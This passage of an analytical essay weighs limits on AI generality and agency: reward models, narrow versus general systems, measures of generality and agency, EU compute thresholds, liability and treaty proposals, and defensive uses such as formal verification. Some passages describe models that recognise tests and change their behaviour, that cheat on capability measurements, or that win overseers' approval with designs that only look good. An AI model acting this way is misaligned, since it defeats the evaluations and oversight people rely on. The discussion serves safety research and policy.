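Millidge adds that people love to discuss their values, so a model trained on what they write has plenty to learn from. He doesn't think this solves alignment, because somebody still has to decide which values to instil and work out how to instil them, and a system that optimises directly against a reward model may find bad answers that score well.

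These are good reasons to expect broad models to be competent judges, but they are little evidence that a model will act on its judgements, which MIRI's researchers consider the hard part. The point about proofs also has limits, because judging can be about as hard as designing, as in Yudkowsky's example of a DNA sequence whose effects nobody can predict.

The first reason counts against limiting breadth in particular. A small reward model works because the large model underneath already represents people and their concerns. A weather model has no such representations, so a developer couldn't add a working reward model to it. Removing a general model's agency, as LawZero proposes, would leave its ability to judge intact.

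The values a model acquires from pretraining also reflect the quirks of their source. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, a 2026 conference paper, found that reward models differ in how strongly they favour personal achievement over connection to other people. The difference was already present in the language models they were built from, and it was surprisingly durable when the researchers varied the source and amount of preference data. A company that trains a reward model on its customers' preferences may still get some of the original language model's preferences.

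*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 essay written at the AI company Goodfire, replies directly to views like Millidge's. It applies Soares's contrast between false beliefs and wrong goals to what a model corrects by itself after training. A model that has learned a false rule about logarithms may find and discard it when its simulation of a suspension bridge goes wrong. But if training has also left the model with a desire to make people psychologically dependent on it, that desire won't make the simulation fail, so whether the model tries to get rid of it depends on what else the model already wants.

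A model that wanted to have whatever values its trainers intended would correct itself, but the trainers would first have to instil that desire firmly enough to outweigh its other desires.

The essay's other argument is that training may select against good values even when the trainers can see everything the model does. A model with something like human empathy might spend time on whether ten million calculus problems are the best use of its efforts. A model with a stranger objective, better suited to calculus, would score slightly higher, and training would favour it. I find this less convincing than the bridge example because it assumes that caring about people makes a model noticeably worse at every problem, whereas being conscientious doesn't slow an accountant's arithmetic.

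### Do more capable models follow intent better?

If Millidge were right about alignment as a whole, and not only about judgement, models that know more should also behave better in situations their developers didn't train for. The evidence from 2026 is mixed.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a test of whether training a model on descriptions of good behaviour makes it behave well. Midtraining is a stage between a model's general training on text and its training as an assistant. At this stage, OpenAI compared the effects of training on documents about aligned AI systems with those of training on documents about misaligned ones. The documents changed the model's behaviour on tests that resembled them, but on realistic conversations and agent tasks, the two kinds of document led to about the same scores. OpenAI describes these as early negative results and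 hopes that other versions of the method will carry over better. The results are also mildly reassuring, because training on documents about misaligned AI did not make the model behave much worse in realistic settings than training on documents about aligned AI.

Some models can also tell when they are being tested and change their behaviour accordingly. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* mentions this, and also that models now make things up less often. Recognising a test takes some understanding of what testers are looking for, so in this case knowing more about people makes a model harder to evaluate. The cheating that complicated METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol is a similar case, because a model able to find a way around a test very likely knows enough to work out that the testers would object.

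So the remaining failures look more like weak or misdirected motivation than ignorance of what people want. That favours MIRI's side of the argument with Barnett, but it doesn't show what a strictly narrow system would lose.

### Keeping an AI ignorant of people

Some researchers think an AI's ignorance of people would itself be a safeguard. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant make this case in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They use "human model" to mean any model of what people prefer, what they approve of, or how they think, and they wanted more research on AI that works well without one.

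Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is that an AI system's work is harder to check if the system can model the people checking it. For example, a system might design a mass transit network for a new city, which planners then examine before anyone builds it. If the system knows nothing about what planners find convincing, a design that looks good to them probably is good. But if it has an accurate model of the planners, it may have found a design that merely looks good, which is often easier. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject, so that a higher mark shows less about what the student knows.

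Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be, and what could cancel it. Suppose planners approve 90% of good designs.

| The system | Share of its designs that are good | Share of bad designs that planners approve | Chance that an approved design is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows what convinces planners | 10% | 60% | 14% |
| Doesn't know, and designs equally well | 10% | 10% | 50% |
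| Doesn't know, and designs worse as a result | 2% | 10% | 16% |

In the middle row, the designer's ignorance makes the planners' approval much more informative. But a designer that doesn't know how far people will walk or when they travel will probably produce fewer good transit systems. In the last row, that loss cancels nearly all the benefit.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about mistakes in building the system. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of a goal, a system meant to solve puzzles will avoid solving them, while one meant to satisfy people's deepest preferences will work to frustrate them. Manipulation is another concern, because a system that can predict how people will respond to a message needs little more to choose messages for their effect. A system that accurately represents what people care about would also give an extortionist something to threaten. And a sufficiently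 detailed simulation of a person might be able to suffer.

They acknowledge that even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who set them. They also find it unclear how anyone would turn a vague wish into an exact task without modelling people, or how a superhuman theorem prover would by itself produce a better future.

Yudkowsky had described a more specific version of the idea, which he called a behaviorist genie, after the psychologists who refused to discuss what went on inside people's heads. According to Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, such a system could understand materials and machines as well as its developers liked, but could model minds only in a few simple ways they had approved in advance. The restriction would cover its programmers' minds, its own, and those of distant superintelligences. This is meant to prevent the system from deceiving its programmers,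 make it harder for it to improve itself, and stop it from reasoning about the kind of manipulators that Christiano imagined in other universes.

To build such a genie, developers would need to detect every attempt to model a person or anything people have influenced, which includes most of what goes on in a city or an economy. The genie would also still need most of the usual safety measures, such as a willingness to accept correction.

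Christiano thought the idea wasn't worth much attention yet. In a comment on Arbital, he wrote that it would be shocking if people accepted such a large loss of usefulness for the sake of safety. He also doubted that it would make the problem much easier. He argued that if developers have nearly solved how to control an AI, but it becomes dangerous once it starts thinking about people, then something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble some other way. I think this is right about a very capable system with a bad goal. It is less persuasive against Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about checking, which would apply even to a system with no hidden aims.

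Evan Hubinger discussed a simpler approach in 2020 under the name STEM AI. Developers would train an AI only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would inspect its internal workings to make sure it wasn't modelling anything else. Without detailed knowledge of human behaviour, it would be much worse at tricking people. It could still be very valuable, for instance in curing diseases. But Hubinger noted that it couldn't help with alignment research, which requires thinking about people. It might therefore speed up the development of technology, including more dangerous AI, without helping anyone control the results.

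In a later conversation with Garrabrant, Rohin Shah of DeepMind doubted that researchers could get far while avoiding human models almost entirely, partly because an AI can learn general reasoning from people much more easily than it can discover it from scratch. He was also more hopeful than Garrabrant that people could learn to oversee systems that do model them. He still thought it was worth steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. This seems sensible whichever of them is right, and a company could do it without new techniques.

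### A protein designer that can't recognise a harmful request

Narrow biological tools are already in the position that critics of caps describe. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) describes how researchers at a drug company turned their own software to a harmful purpose. They had used it to look for treatments for conditions such as Alzheimer's disease. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, they then asked it for substances similar to a nerve agent, and were struck by how closely this resembled their everyday work. Some of the company's candidate drugs act on the same target in the body as the nerve agent.

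The software designs small molecules. It has no motive to hurt anybody and no way to form one, so it is unlikely to cause the disasters that worry Soares. But it also can't tell whether its user is a pharmacologist or a poisoner, and neither could software that designs proteins.

*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) offers evidence on whether a model that understands people would do better. It gave 32 general language models 631 requests to design toxic proteins and measured how often their answers were harmful. It then added a separate, purpose-built filter. Results for some of the models are below.

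| Model | Harmful answers | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 50.7% | 0.48% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 31.2% | 0.48% |
| GPT-4o | 25.2% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24.1% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.9% | 0.32% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.7% | 0% |

All of these models can identify poisoning people as wrong, and they still failed often. GPT-5.2 did hardly better than GPT-4o, a much older model. Greater skill may even be a disadvantage here, because a weaker model will more often produce a design that wouldn't work. The models lacked knowledge about proteins rather than people, and a narrow filter could supply it.

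*BioFirewall* (2026), which proposes its own screening system, agrees that a language model makes a poor screen for biological designs. The model can't reliably evaluate a raw sequence, users can persuade it to change its verdict, and there is no guarantee of how often it will wrongly block a legitimate researcher. Wrongful blocking matters because some toxic proteins are useful. For example, *A Blind Spot in Alignment* lists plectasin, which has uses in designing antimicrobial drugs, with a 0.41 probability of being unsafe.

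For this kind of system, an outside check can largely substitute for understanding, but getting people to use one is difficult. Bengio and colleagues found in 2026 that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. Of the best-performing tools, 23% had a high potential for misuse, and more than 60% of those were fully open source, so a user could remove a built-in filter. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 such tools across 76 countries.

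A check is harder to remove if it happens outside the design tool. A design is harmless until somebody makes it, and many customers order the necessary genetic material from specialised companies, which screen what they sell. *BioFirewall* describes 2025 work in which researchers showed that openly available design tools could produce variants that got past this screening. The researchers then worked with four of the companies on software updates that caught more of these variants. The companies will have to keep updating their screening as the design tools improve.

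### A household robot and unstated harms

Outside checks have a much harder time with a household robot. Suppose its owner asks it to clear the kitchen table, which has 500 crumbs at one end and a half-finished jigsaw of 500 pieces at the other. The robot has no model of people. To protect against unstated harms, its designers have given it a general penalty for changing things, one of the methods that Kumar and Garrabrant list as not requiring a human model. For each end of the table, the robot's score is:

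10 − *p* × (number of objects thrown away)

The robot will sweep up the crumbs only if the penalty *p* is below 0.02, but it will leave the jigsaw alone only if *p* is above 0.02. No single penalty achieves both, because the difference between a crumb and a jigsaw piece depends on what somebody cares about.

The robot might notice that jigsaw pieces rarely join up by accident and infer that somebody wanted them that way. Researchers have studied this kind of inference, and it would work well for the jigsaw. But it amounts to a crude model of humans, and a robot that kept extending that model to shopping lists, medicine boxes and children's drawings would soon know a good deal about the household.

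Some dangers can be prevented without such knowledge. Limits on the robot's speed and strength protect a toddler whether or not the robot knows what a toddler is, and its owner can forbid it to touch the stove. These limits work because burns and broken bones are much the same in every home. But nobody would think to write a rule about the sourdough jar. The owner could have the robot ask about every item, but that would take longer than clearing the table without the robot.

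Another possibility is to put the understanding in a separate system. A narrow controller would move the arms, and a general model that takes no actions would estimate the chance that each plan would upset somebody in the house. This is the guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose, applied to housework, and Millidge's reasons for thinking that judging is easier than doing are also reasons to expect it to work. Somebody would still have to build a system with broad knowledge of people, but that system wouldn't have to control the arms.

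The arrangement would lose much of its value if the designers rewarded the controller for getting its plans approved, because the controller could learn to win approval instead of avoiding harm. They could prevent this by using the checker only to block plans, never to reward the controller.

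## Can limits on generality and agency be defined and enforced?

A robot's designers can use their judgement to decide which part should be narrow and which should only check plans. But a law or company policy needs a measure of generality or agency that a reluctant developer can't easily dispute, and whoever enforces it has to find out who has exceeded the limit.

### Measuring generality

The most precise definition is also the least usable. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is anything that answers the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game. The agent's score is:

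Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

The sum runs over every environment *μ* that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that agent *π* can expect in *μ*. *K*(*μ*) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes *μ*, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight, as in the universal prior.

If a guessing game takes 5 bits to describe and chess takes 30, their weights are 1/32 and about one in a billion. A program that wins every game of chess but gets no reward anywhere else scores about a billionth, while a crude learner that gets half the reward in the guessing game scores at least 1/64. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below an agent that only keeps a table of which action has brought the best reward after each observation.

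A cap on generality would need that ranking, but nobody can compute it. Finding *K* requires ruling out every shorter program, but some of those run forever, and no general method can tell which ones will eventually stop. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) concede that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward. The score also depends on the programming language, because an environment with a short description in one language may need a longer one in another.

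Even if someone could compute the formula, a regulator couldn't use it to cap breadth while leaving agency alone, or the reverse. The formula applies to agents that pursue rewards, so breadth, skill and goal-seeking all raise the same score.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a more practical approach, using the kinds of test that psychologists give people. It defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides this into ten abilities worth 10% each. Some questions are very easy, such as what happens when somebody drops a glass bottle on concrete. Anyone can run the tests by hand, but they leave out physical skills and economically valuable specialised know-how.

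| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

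A regulator could use this table, but capping the total score would work poorly. If the law forbade scores above 50%, OpenAI could have brought GPT-5 down to 47% by disabling its vision and hearing, and it would have written, reasoned and done mathematics as well as before. The total also doesn't show whether a system has the ability that worries Byrnes most, which is to keep learning without help. GPT-5 would have scored 67% with either perfect long-term memory storage or perfect vision and hearing. Separate limits on each ability would work better, as long as developers didn't make their systems score badly on purpose.

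The battery includes planning, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that it leaves out autonomous agency, and that the definition doesn't specify whether performing well when prompted is enough.

### Measuring agency

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal test for agency. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe can block the water, but it fails this test because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

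In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares, with cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it heads left, 0.30. An experimenter then changes the odds so that the cheese is on the left with probability 0.9, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse switches to heading left, it was choosing its direction to get the cheese, whereas if it keeps heading right, it was only following a habit.

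Whether a system counts as an agent depends on where the experimenter draws its boundary. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat won't change its behavior, so it isn't an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The network usually can't adapt once training has stopped, so only the network and its training process together count as an agent.

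This test would be awkward to use in a law. A company could truthfully say that the frozen network it sells does not count as an agent, even though the network may still pursue the goal it learned. A regulator would have to include the training process in the test, but then many thermostats would count as agents too. The test works well on the invoice loop, which changes its action whenever the predictor learns that a different action gets customers to pay.

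MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure agency by degree. They ask how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. Suppose a mouse can see the cheese, there is no ice, and it goes the right way 80% of the time. The best goal-based model is a mouse that wants cheese but is only 80% reliable. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the mouse's actual choices, minus the same figure for a coin toss:

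0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. So would a mouse that always avoided the cheese, since its choices are just as unlikely to be an accident. A mouse that moved at random would score 0.

One of the paper's theorems would help an inspector look for long-term goals. If a system can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, it must appear at least as goal-directed towards the nearer outcome as towards the distant one. An agent with plans for next week should therefore show evidence of them in what it does about tomorrow.

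Setting a legal limit on the score would be much harder. The maximum grows with the number of choices, reaching 6.9 for ten two-way choices, so no single limit suits every task. The inspector also has to guess at a list of the system's possible targets, and the score can be misleadingly low if the real target is missing. If the list includes the system's own outputs, any system that doesn't act at random can get the maximum, which is why MacDermott and colleagues think scoring a language model on the text it writes would tell us little. Two almost identical systems can also get very different scores if one early choice leads them into different situations. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds conceptual and technical problems in the definition and concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. That may be too pessimistic for simulated mice in small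 grids, where the measure gives sensible results, but nobody has shown that it works on a commercial agent.

A laboratory that wanted a numerical limit today would probably use METR's time horizon, though it doesn't measure whether an agent has goals of its own. A policy that banned models with horizons above 24 hours would also need a rule for counting cheating, because GPT-5.6 Sol was either under that limit or far over it depending on how cheating was counted.

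### How the European Union separates general from narrow

European lawmakers had to define general-purpose AI before there was a good way to measure generality. By early 2023, several competing definitions had been proposed for the EU's AI Act. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) assesses four approaches to distinguishing systems with a fixed purpose from those without one. The final Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

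The European Commission published guidelines in July 2025 to clarify which models count as general-purpose. According to its *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens would therefore take 7.5 × 10²² operations, just under the threshold. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* lists that model among the Commission's eight reference cases, along with a smaller model that is over the threshold, with one billion parameters and 6.5 × 10²³ training operations.

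Despite the presumption, a model below the threshold counts as general-purpose if it is competent at a wide enough range of tasks, and a model above it doesn't if its range is narrow. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird, gives examples of models that are too narrow: those that only transcribe speech, only fill in missing parts of an image, or generate songs but need the user to supply the lyrics. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds models for weather forecasting and gaming. WeatherNext would therefore be narrow under European law however much computation Google used to train it.

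These cases are easy, but it is harder to say whether a model that drafts contracts, summarises judgments and advises tenants is doing one task, law, or many. The guidelines leave such questions to case-by-case assessment, and I doubt that any definition could avoid this.

The Act also sets no cap on generality, but it requires developers of general-purpose models to document their models, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. If a model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, the law presumes that it poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines.

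The rules are weak when somebody turns a predictor into an agent. A company that modifies another company's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if this takes more than a third of the original training computation. If the original took 9 × 10²⁴ operations, the company could normally use up to 3 × 10²⁴ to train the model to act without taking on those duties. Even above that amount, its duties would cover only the modification.

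### Counting computation

Regulators like to count the operations needed to train a model because they can do it before the model exists, since companies have to reserve the computers in advance. A test of generality needs a finished model. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that more capable models are likely to have dangerous abilities that nobody has seen in earlier ones, so a regulator can't just wait for a known danger to appear.

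Aguirre wants hard caps on computation, enforced through both law and hardware. *Keep the Future Human* explains that he relies on hardware because software, unlike chips, is easy to copy, crosses borders trivially and can change in an instant. Suppose the law allowed at most 10²⁷ operations to train a model and 10²⁰ operations per second to run one. A training run at the limit would fully occupy 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, for about 116 days, which would be hard to hide from inspectors.

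A developer could try to get around the training cap by having a huge model write the training data for a small one. Aguirre's counting method addresses this by including every computation that could have changed an output. That covers preparing the data and, if another AI produced the data, the computation behind that AI. A small model that took 10²⁴ operations to train on text from a model that took 10²⁷ would therefore be over the cap. The count excludes the computation behind material that a person has significantly changed, so developers and inspectors would presumably argue about how much editing is significant.

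A cap on computation limits generality only indirectly. It would not affect AlphaFold, which needed little computation, and this fits Aguirre's aims. But the cap would ban a narrow system that needed an enormous training run and allow a general agent that needed a modest one.

### How a fixed limit erodes

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, a fixed number of operations does as much after *t* years as *g*^*t* times that number did at the start. Suppose efficiency triples every year:

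| Years after the law passes | What 10²⁷ operations can do, compared with the first year | Operations needed to match the first year's limit | Chips needed for 116 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 time as much | 10²⁷ | 100,000 |
| 1 | 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 33,000 |
| 2 | 9 times | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 11,000 |
| 4 | 81 times | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 1,200 |
| 6 | 729 times | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 140 |

If efficiency only doubled each year, the four-year figure would be 16 instead of 81.

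Legal models would become far more capable than lawmakers intended. Enforcement would also get harder, since inspectors who could easily find 100,000 chips might miss 1,200. The regulator could cut the limit by two thirds every year, but it would need a reliable estimate of efficiency gains and a rule for models that were legal when trained.

The EU has a similar problem with its 10²⁵ threshold, which is supposed to identify models as capable as the most advanced ones. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that the figure reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. As companies spend more, the threshold covers models that are nowhere near the frontier, and as efficiency improves, models below it can do what only models above it could do before. The Commission has a duty to adjust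 the number when technology requires it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review among that year's priorities, but in April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change.

### Liability

Aguirre's liability rules more directly target the properties he cares about. *Keep the Future Human* proposes that the law treat creating and operating highly general, capable and autonomous AI as an "abnormally dangerous" activity. Liability for any harm would then be strict, so a victim wouldn't have to prove carelessness. It would also be joint and several, so the victim could recover the full amount from any responsible company. If an agent wiped a hospital's records, the hospital could claim its full losses from the developer even if another firm was running the agent. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross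 negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

Safe harbours would return a company to ordinary liability, which in the United States usually depends on fault. One covers "weak" AI, which roughly means systems that perform below expert level at their tasks. Another covers models below a computation threshold set at no more than a tenth of the caps. These exemptions would give developers a reason to choose limited systems without an official having to approve each one.

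Like any other computation threshold, this one would weaken as efficiency improved. If efficiency tripled every year, then in about two years a model using a tenth of the permitted computation would match one originally built at the cap, and it would still qualify for the safe harbour. The definition should last longer, because a court can judge a system by what it did instead of how much computation it took. But the court would do this only after the harm had occurred. Strict liability should make a solvent company careful about a £50 million accident, but it adds little deterrence against a disaster that would bankrupt the company anyway.

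### What the political proposals would permit

The best-known recent proposals target an AI's level of capability rather than its generality or agency. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. It concerns systems that would outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would seem to cover a superhuman version of Scientist AI, even though it doesn't act, and would not cover an ordinary office agent.

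MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would also require member countries to forbid activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence, because nobody knows how much more progress would produce it, and somebody might build it by accident. Current, safe applications could continue. Countries could allow some kinds of AI that stay far from superintelligence, but only under international supervision. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

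On 30 November 2026, Britain's Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

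| Proposal | A narrow superhuman system | A general agent like today's | A superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, without the duties for general-purpose models | Yes, with duties | Yes, with the duties for systemic risk |
| Aguirre's caps and liability | Yes, below the computation cap | Yes, below the cap, with strict liability if it is capable enough | Not until people can control it |
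| Statement on Superintelligence | Yes | Yes | Not without scientific consensus and public support |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Yes, if it stays far from superintelligence, perhaps under supervision | Existing ones, but not steps towards stronger ones | No |
| Manchester Compact | Yes | Yes, if people can intervene | Apparently yes, if people stay in control |

The compact sounds closest to a cap on agency, but a right to intervene is much weaker than a duty to approve each step. OpenAI's agents already meet a version of the weaker standard, since staff can interrupt them. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, so the compact's wording may matter more than usual.

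Of these proposals, only MIRI's draft might forbid a company from turning a general predictor into an agent, and only if inspectors judged this to be a material step towards superintelligence. Aguirre's liability rules would just make it more expensive. Inspectors can count chips, but they could miss this conversion, which may take only a few lines of code. A law limiting agency would therefore be more likely to work if it applied where agents act on the outside world, for example by forbidding banks to accept payments that no person has approved.

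## How much protection would capped systems give?

Even a cap that worked perfectly would protect people only from the systems it applied to. If one company makes its agents get permission for each step, a competitor can still sell agents without that restriction. The protection caps give therefore depends on how many developers adopt them and on whether capped systems can help defend people against uncapped ones.

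### Why a safe system might be too weak to help

Yudkowsky doubts that AI weak enough to be safe could provide such a defence. In *AGI Ruin*, he compares a very weak AI to a sponge, which is perfectly safe but won't stop a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later. His argument has four steps:

1. Chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do it too.
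2. If the leaders all hold back, this only delays the danger, unless progress in both hardware and software stops worldwide.
3. Somebody must therefore use AI for a "pivotal" task, one big enough to stop everybody else. His example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI. He doesn't recommend this, but thinks it only slightly overestimates the power required.
4. No AI that could do this would be safe just because it was weak. If weak tools were enough, people could do the job today.

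He also argues that developers couldn't let a system practise such a task a million times. The system would have to apply its skills far outside its training, where its alignment may not carry over. A cap that keeps a system close to what it has practised would therefore also keep it from doing anything pivotal.

The fourth step is persuasive for a single dramatic act, since opponents of roughly equal strength would resist it. It is less persuasive for work that people already know how to do but can't afford. For example, experts could prove software free of certain bugs long before AI could, but the work took years and few projects paid for it. A fairly safe system could change a lot by making such work cheap.

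### Many small contributions

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano rejects the third step. He argues that aligned AI systems could reduce the danger in several ways, none of which needs to be decisive. They could advance alignment research, demonstrate the risk convincingly, and use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. Insecure computers are one example. If defenders have already fixed them, a rogue system has fewer machines to take over.

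Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% a year, and five separate measures each remove a fifth of the remaining risk. Together they bring it down to about 3.3% a year, though none comes close to solving the problem alone. But over 20 years, a 3.3% annual risk adds up to about 49%, compared with 88% at 10% a year. Gradual defence therefore mostly gives people more time, which somebody has to use to find a lasting solution. Yudkowsky criticises restraint on the same grounds.

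Christiano expects more warning than Yudkowsky does. He thinks that by the time an AI can build molecular machines, earlier systems will have done slightly less impressive things, and people will have had the chance to use those systems for research and defence.

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, proposes in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that many people and institutions could change humanity's course through separate acts. He accepts that this takes more coordination, but thinks it may be more practical and less reckless than one team acting alone. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, he argues that planning to shut down every other project by force harms the institutions that adopt the plan.

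These replies don't show that capped systems would be good enough. Christiano means aligned AI in general, which could include powerful agents. Vanessa Kosoy, who prefers the term "AI defense system" to "pivotal act", points out in *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* that such a defence still requires aligned AI capable enough to run it. Spreading the work over many systems lowers the ability each one needs, but the defence as a whole still has to keep up with the strongest attacker.

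A treaty could stop dangerous projects without any AI. Christiano thinks a policy that restricts powerful computers would be an unusual success by historical standards, but still much more likely than Yudkowsky thinks survival is. He also concedes that countries have often failed to coordinate even when the stakes were clear and the temptation to cheat was much smaller. Yudkowsky now calls for a worldwide ban, so he also relies on governments rather than AI to stop dangerous projects. A ban that covered chips and research would meet the condition in his second step, if governments could enforce it. Capped systems would then only need to provide enough benefits to make the ban bearable, which is much easier than defeating a superintelligence.

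### Alignment research and biological defence

Christiano expects AI to help with alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous, by suggesting ideas, spotting problems with them and proposing changes. He thinks that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it will also be able to greatly speed up alignment research. This help doesn't obviously require an agent, since researchers could put their proposals to a system like Scientist AI.

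As Hubinger noted about STEM AI, a system that knows little about people couldn't provide much of this help. A narrow system could still do parts of the work, such as searching a network for the signals that accompany a false answer.

The value of any such help depends on whether people can tell good alignment ideas from bad ones. Christiano argues that checking is much easier than inventing in almost every research field, and that Yudkowsky is far too confident that people couldn't check an AI's contributions. He is probably right about most suggestions, which researchers can test on small models. It is harder to judge a method that works on every model people can safely test but fails on a stronger one, because, as Christiano acknowledges, there may be no clear evidence of that failure in advance.

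Narrow systems are already good at some defensive tasks in biology. A protein model could propose antibodies against a new virus, and screening software could check orders for genetic material. In Yudkowsky's story of how a superintelligence might kill everyone, one step is emailing DNA sequences to a company that makes the proteins. Better screening would make that step harder, although a superintelligence could look for a design the software doesn't recognise.

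Capping a protein model by filtering viral data out of its training also removes knowledge needed to design vaccines. Even an excellent vaccine design has to be tested, manufactured and distributed before it protects anyone, and designing it faster doesn't shorten those steps much.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Software security offers better evidence, because AI systems have already done a lot of defensive work there. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, published a project in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the project as a way to get guarantees that used to take experts years.

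The project began with existing fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. A fuzz test can reveal a bug but can't rule one out, whereas a proof can cover every input. Trying all of the roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible 16-byte inputs at a million a second would take around 10²⁵ years.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that Anthropic's team turned each fuzz test into a mathematical statement that the compiled program exits normally for any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude then wrote proofs for 239 such tests, and the kernel of Rocq, a system for writing formal proofs, checked them. This took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the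 proofs total about 180 million lines, and that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

People can trust Claude's proofs without trusting its motives. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and makes the model try again. The checker is a small program that people can examine carefully. Yudkowsky's DNA example is almost the reverse, because users can't evaluate what the system gives them.

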